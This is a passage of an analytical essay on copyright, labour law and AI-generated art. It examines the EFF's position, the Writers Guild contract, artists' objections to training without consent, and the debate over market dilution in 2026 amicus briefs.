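Doctorow also set out the exceptions. If a person creatively rewrites some sentences of a machine-written novel, only those sentences have copyright. A prompt can have copyright if it is creative enough, though the picture it produces does not. In his view, someone who chooses the best of many generated pictures may get very thin protection for that choice. In an animation, copyright might cover a character that a person drew but not the movements that a machine gave it.

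So a studio can generate a draft and pay someone to change it, rather than choose between a writer and an unprotected script. Copyright will cover only part of the result, but a rival who wants to copy the unprotected parts has to know which they are, and the studio has little reason to say. Applicants must disclose machine-made material when they register a work, so the rule relies heavily on their honesty. Doctorow raised this problem of proof himself. Honest artists face it too, because they may have to show that they did the work.

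Invented figures show how the Guild's contract changes the calculation. Suppose that full control of a story is worth $500,000 to a studio, a writer charges $150,000 for a script, and a quick rewrite of a machine's draft costs $20,000. Hiring the writer gains the studio $350,000. Filming the machine's draft unaltered gives the studio no control of the story. But if the rewrite secures four-fifths of the control, worth $400,000, the studio gains $380,000 and will prefer the machine's draft.

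Under Article 72, whoever rewrites that draft gets a first writer's pay. The same plan then costs $150,000 and leaves the studio only $250,000 ahead, so the studio is better off hiring a writer from the start. The copyright rule gives the studio a reason to involve a human, but without the union contract, that rule may produce little more than poorly paid touch-up work.

The penalty also depends on how much the buyer needs to own the result. Stroud noted that a film made from a machine's script might still have copyright as a visual work, even if its characters and story did not. That would hurt a franchise much more than a film with no expected sequel. Among illustrators' clients, a comics publisher needs to own its characters, while an advertiser who wants one picture for a month may not care about owning it.

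The lack of copyright is an even weaker penalty in the stock-image market. Customers there normally buy a licence and never own the copyright, so its absence matters little to them unless they want to keep others from using the same picture. Customers readily bought generated pictures in the marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied. The seller of a generated picture loses the power to stop copying, but a stock-image firm can still charge for a searchable collection and a quick download.

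### Illustrators without a union

Most of the people the essay set out to protect can't copy the Guild's approach. Many illustrators and nearly all stock contributors are freelancers with no union to bargain for them. If they agreed on a minimum fee, or jointly refused to sign training clauses, US antitrust law could treat the agreement as price fixing between independent businesses. The law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but independent contractors can't count on the same protection. The essay recommended the Guild's approach to artists without discussing this obstacle.

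Doctorow's answer is to change labour law. In an essay first published in May 2024, he credited the writers' success to sectoral bargaining, in which a union negotiates with all the major employers at once, and said this was illegal in nearly every other kind of labour market. He argued that if artists are willing to ask Congress for a new copyright law that won't help them, they could ask for a labour law that will, alongside fast-food workers and truck drivers instead of their bosses.

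A law letting employees bargain across an industry would have a larger coalition behind it, but it would also face more opposition, because employers in every industry would have a reason to resist. Doctorow acknowledged that the artists' bosses would not lobby for such a law. He did not say whether it would cover independent contractors. A right limited to employees would not help freelance illustrators unless Congress also extended the exemption from competition law to them.

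His second suggestion would suit freelancers better. If lawmakers want to change copyright, he wrote, they should look at collective licensing, because a publisher or studio can't make an artist sign away a right that the artist doesn't hold individually. This is a significant concession, because collective licensing would presumably still require AI companies to pay for training. Doctorow's objection, then, is to a right that each artist can sell alone. He did not explain who would set the price or how a collecting body would divide the money among the makers of billions of pictures.

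In February 2025, the EFF published a longer list of remedies outside copyright: stronger competition rules and enforcement, worker protections, comprehensive privacy laws, environmental protections and media literacy. It gave an argument only for competition enforcement, which it considered a better check on big technology and media companies than a licensing requirement, because licensing would entrench them. It did not say which rules should change or which companies regulators should act against. It only named the other four remedies, including worker protections, the remedy that matters most to artists' pay.

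News photographers can still sell to both Getty and Shutterstock because the British regulator's demands ended the firms' merger. But stricter competition enforcement, the EFF's best-developed remedy, could also be used against freelancers who try to set fees together. Unless lawmakers exempt them, illustrators could find it harder to follow the Guild's example.

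## How artists and commentators responded

No named artist appears to have published a reply to the essay. The people discussed below wrote about image generators in general, or about the position on copyright that EFF has defended since. The artists among them mostly objected to how AI companies got the pictures they trained on, which the essay largely didn't discuss. Trendacosta and Doctorow mentioned the question of whether AI art is "especially unfair" because of its unlicensed training data, but left it to Walsh's post, which is about the law.

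### Consent

Karla Ortiz is a concept artist who has worked on *Black Panther* and other Marvel films, and one of the plaintiffs suing Stability AI. In July 2023 she told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies had used artists' work without consent, credit or compensation. In *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023), she described finding a website in April 2022 that showed AI-generated imitations of her friends' work under their names, without their permission. She later found almost all of her fine art in the LAION index. She said that by December 2022 people had used the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski in prompts about 400,000 times, and that this was a low estimate.

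Ortiz said she was not opposed to generative AI, but she wanted an opt-in rule letting companies train only on work whose owners had agreed. She thought letting artists opt out was not enough, because a picture's influence is hard to remove from a trained model and because strangers repost artists' work where the artists can't find it. She also asked Congress to require disclosure of training data and to reaffirm that copyright needs a human author. The essay agrees with her on the last point.

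The essay's prediction about who would profit from a training right does not address her complaint. Someone can believe Getty would end up with most of the rights and still think Stability AI should have asked permission. Doctorow later separated the two questions himself, calling his view that training doesn't infringe copyright a technical position rather than a moral one and saying that, on balance, he opposed AI art.

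But the essay does identify a weakness in opt-in as a remedy. Ortiz complained that Adobe had never let its stock contributors opt in to training Firefly, which denied them the chance to negotiate. If Adobe had asked, it could have made agreement a condition of selling on Adobe Stock, and the contributors, unlike the game performers, had no union to help them resist. Malevé (2024) similarly argues in *Lost in Compression* that Stability AI appropriated pictures directly, while a stock agency appropriates them by contract, using its dominant market position.

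Penguin Random House now prints a notice reserving its books from the European Union's exception for text and data mining, as giovanh (2025) points out in *Why training AI can't be IP theft*. The head of the Society of Authors welcomed such notices. The notice is in the publisher's name, though, and does not specify who would get the money if the publisher later licensed the book for training.

### Whether training is theft

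Many artists call AI art theft, and *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze, 2024) examines what they might mean. An open letter from artists, journalists and academics called the scraping of images "the greatest art heist in history", but Goetze treats the phrase as rhetoric because scraping didn't deprive anyone of a painting. Plagiarism describes some cases better, since a generator sometimes reproduces a training image and users can imitate a living artist closely enough to take commissions away. But reproductions are uncommon and many users don't imitate any particular artist, so these cases don't show that image generators inherently depend on theft.

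Goetze concludes that the theft is of labour, adapting an argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. In this argument, people own themselves and therefore their labour. When they mix that labour with materials they are free to use, they own the result. Illustrators work with techniques, stories and ideas that belong to everyone, so they own the finished pictures. A company that trains on those pictures without permission is like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain, because the baker's own work gives him no right to the grain.

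The argument seems to make artists thieves too, since they learn from each other's pictures without asking. Goetze replies that sharing comes with shared expectations, and that anyone who wants to use a picture in a way those expectations don't cover has to ask. Artists who post pictures online generally accept that other people will study them, but until recently most had no idea that companies were collecting the same pictures to build generators. Goetze compares these artists to people who post personal news for their friends and find that Facebook uses it to target advertising.

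This answer works well for pictures that artists posted before 2022. It applies less clearly to later ones because artists now know that companies scrape the web, though knowing about a practice isn't the same as accepting it. Goetze's standard also rules out more than scraping. Under it, Adobe should probably have asked its contributors again before training Firefly, whatever their contracts allowed, because they had expected to license their pictures to customers.

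Goetze also argues from distributive justice, drawing on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are fair only if they benefit the worst off. Goetze argues that generators take opportunities from artists who were already disadvantaged, while companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft collect the gains. Goetze thinks royalties would not fix this, because a generator would still work at a speed and scale that no artist can match. In the model by Luo and colleagues, paying artists does not fix their loss of sales either, but it does leave them with more income.

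Speed and scale have little to do with theft, however, since a generator trained entirely with permission has them too. Goetze says in a note that an older type of generator, trained with permission on a smaller set of pictures, would avoid the ethical faults of the current ones. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that royalties would not remove the injustice. Consent and displacement look like separate complaints, and requiring permission addresses only consent.

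*AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (Jiang et al., 2023) lists reputational damage, economic loss, plagiarism and copyright infringement among the harms to artists. Goetze uses Sarah Andersen's experience to show how reputational damage could happen. Trolls had edited her comics to add racist messages, and she had to explain to angry readers that the edits weren't hers. Soon afterwards she learned that generators could imitate aspects of her style, which could make such a campaign much easier to repeat.

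A training right might do more to prevent this harm than the essay suggested. An artist who publishes independently could use the right to refuse to let their work be used for training, without needing any bargaining power.

### The comparison with a human learner

The EFF essay compared training with the way small children call every animal a "doggie" until adults correct them. Jiang and colleagues object to comparing a generator with a human learner, and Ortiz called the comparison a false equivalency. She told the senators that artists look at other people's pictures but also draw on technical knowledge and their own lives, and that very few can imitate another artist convincingly. She also thought that saying machines "learn" excuses the people who chose the training data.

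This objection applies only weakly to the essay, which used the child to explain how a program makes mistakes, not to justify taking pictures. EFF's later court filings rely on the comparison much more. In August 2026 EFF cited the novelist Naomi Novik, who developed her skills by writing fan fiction. It said she had "trained" on existing works and then published fantasy novels that competed with them. But the difference that matters most to Goetze is that a generator draws on billions of pictures and can supply customers all over the world at once, while a single writer like Novik can only write so many novels.

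### Whose side EFF is on

David Newhoff, who writes about copyright, and The Trichordist, a blog on artists' rights, object to EFF's broader position. They say EFF's talk of gatekeepers serves technology companies.

The August filing gives this charge some support. EFF and Chamber of Progress (2026), in their *Brief of Amici Curiae*, asked a federal judge in California to rule for the defendants in a case about training language models on books. Chamber of Progress is a technology industry coalition, and many of its partners develop generative AI. EFF said it joined the case because of its commitment to the public interest and to people "other than commercial stakeholders", which is a little odd in a joint filing with an industry group.

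EFF's other allies include Public Knowledge and the Organization for Transformative Works, which Novik co-founded. Both joined EFF and two technology industry groups in supporting Library Copyright Alliance's *Emmerich v. Particle Media Amicus Brief* (2026). EFF does not seem especially keen on using generated pictures itself. It says its designers make its images by hand, with rare exceptions, partly because they prefer the look and partly to avoid copyright disputes.

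The reasons EFF gave in August deserve an answer regardless of who signed the brief. The plaintiffs argued that training can't be fair use unless the developer lawfully acquired every copy in the data set. EFF replied that researchers and start-ups depend on open collections such as LAION and Common Crawl, an archive of more than 9.5 petabytes of web data. One study found that at least 64 percent of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl. Nobody could trace and license everything in it, and developers would have to leave out works whose owners are unknown. EFF concluded that development would stay with "the very few companies that can afford to make those deals".

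This argument resembles the essay's, except that the winners are the richest AI companies rather than Getty and other firms that commission pictures. Noble, one of the lawyers who signed the August brief, wrote in February 2026 that expensive licences let technology giants lock in their dominance. Both predictions could come true, since the giants could buy licences from Getty while start-ups went without them. But the August brief leaves out artists' contracts, which were central to the essay's case that artists would lose.

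The largest AI companies strongly resist licensing, which is surprising if licensing favours them. OpenAI and Microsoft may owe billions of dollars if they lose the suits over their past training, so their resistance doesn't show what they would prefer in future. Still, it fits the critics' view that free training is worth more to these companies than protection from small rivals. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns for competition, also disagrees with EFF. It told the court in the OpenAI litigation that unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem.

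### Scholars who share the essay's doubts

In *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal* Forum, Mantegna (2024) accepts much of the artists' moral complaint, saying that AI systems threaten creative workers' livelihoods by unethically appropriating their work, but argues that copyright is the wrong remedy. The usual intermediaries would capture the money, with no guarantee that they would pass it on, and individual artists can rarely afford a long lawsuit. Even in continental Europe, where the law recognises an author's personal right to credit, companies get around it with contracts and non-disclosure agreements.

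Mantegna also raises a problem that the EFF essay missed. Models depend on people who label data and moderate content, many of them in poorer countries, and paying only for creative work would put illustrators above these workers. Mantegna mentions taxes, culture funds and a universal basic income as possible alternatives but leaves them for later work, so Mantegna's argument is stronger as a criticism of copyright than as help for an illustrator who is losing commissions now.

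Henderson and colleagues, in *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023), warned that compulsory licensing, which lets anyone use a work for a set fee without asking permission, could strengthen firms that already hold a lot of data. A company whose users have uploaded billions of pictures under its own terms might owe very little, while a newcomer would have to pay for nearly everything. Doctorow's suggestion of collective licensing could have the same effect, depending on how the law treated pictures that a company already had permission to use.

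### Market dilution

Doctorow has compared giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child extra lunch money, since the bullies will take that too. The comparison fits rights that artists must hand over to get their next job better than it fits pictures that a company has already used. Illustrators who kept the copyright in their old work might win damages for past training, whatever their next contract says. The theory of market dilution, which the essay does not discuss, could help them win.

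When courts consider market harm, the fourth fair use factor, they usually ask whether the new work could substitute for the original because it offers the same protected expression. Suppose an illustrator sells pictures of dragons, and a generator trained on them produces thousands of other dragon pictures, none of which resembles hers. On the usual view, she has suffered no harm that counts under copyright law. Under the theory of market dilution, the large number of new pictures harms her by reducing demand for her work, and this harm weighs against fair use.

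*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* notes that the US Copyright Office endorsed the theory in a draft report while conceding that it was "uncharted territory". Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in San Francisco was the first judge to set it out, in *Kadrey v. Meta* in 2025. His remarks have limited force because, as the law professor Matthew Sag stresses, he did not need them to decide the case, the parties had not briefed the point, and Meta won.

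EFF has opposed the market dilution theory in several cases. Its April brief, *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), called market dilution "not a cognizable copyright harm", and the joint brief in August developed the argument. Copyright protects authors' expression but gives them no claim on other works just because readers might buy those instead. If readers choose romance novels made with AI over Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* books, Quinn can't stop them unless the new books are substantially similar to hers. EFF fears that a broader rule would let publishers claim whole genres and styles. In October, it also filed a brief in the OpenAI litigation. McSherry and Noble (2026), in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, wrote that the outcome would affect billions of people whom neither side represents.

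By then the theory of market dilution had become a central issue. According to Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, outside groups and individuals filed 56 briefs in the case, 29 for the plaintiffs and 19 for the defendants, and at least 44 of the 56 discussed the theory. Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, called market dilution "ordinary competition". Unions in the creative industries disagreed and quoted an early OpenAI employee, who had predicted that genre novelists would worry more about losing sales on Amazon as the models improved.

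EFF's legal objection seems strong to anyone who thinks copyright should protect particular works rather than incomes. Its factual objections are weaker, at least for pictures. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* criticizes the theory for assuming that all works in a genre are good substitutes for one another. That criticism is fair for novels, but a customer who needs a picture of an office meeting may not care who made it. Goldberg and Lam found that purchases of human-made stock pictures fell when AI-generated ones arrived.

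EFF also points out that portrait painters once feared the camera, and says that photography revived their trade and let them sell reproductions. Goetze, by contrast, says that photographs largely displaced paintings, which became a luxury, and that few people now paint for a living. EFF accepts that generative AI may be "potentially harmful for some" but says that distorting copyright law is the wrong way to deal with it.

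Even a court that accepted the theory might find it hard to apply to one artist. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that individual rights are a poor fit for collective harms. If 500 of the illustrator's dragons were among the five billion images in Stable Diffusion's training set, they would make up one image in ten million. The generator would have produced just as many dragons if Stability AI had left hers out, so almost none of her loss would come from Stability AI copying her own pictures. A class action might avoid this problem, though Mantegna warns that class members have little control over strategy and sometimes never claim the money they are due.

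A victory based on market dilution would also bring back the problem the essay described, because AI companies would need permission for future training, and licensed generators could flood the market too. So the theory mainly offers artists money for past training, and only if they still own the copyright. Getty could also use the theory for the pictures it owns.
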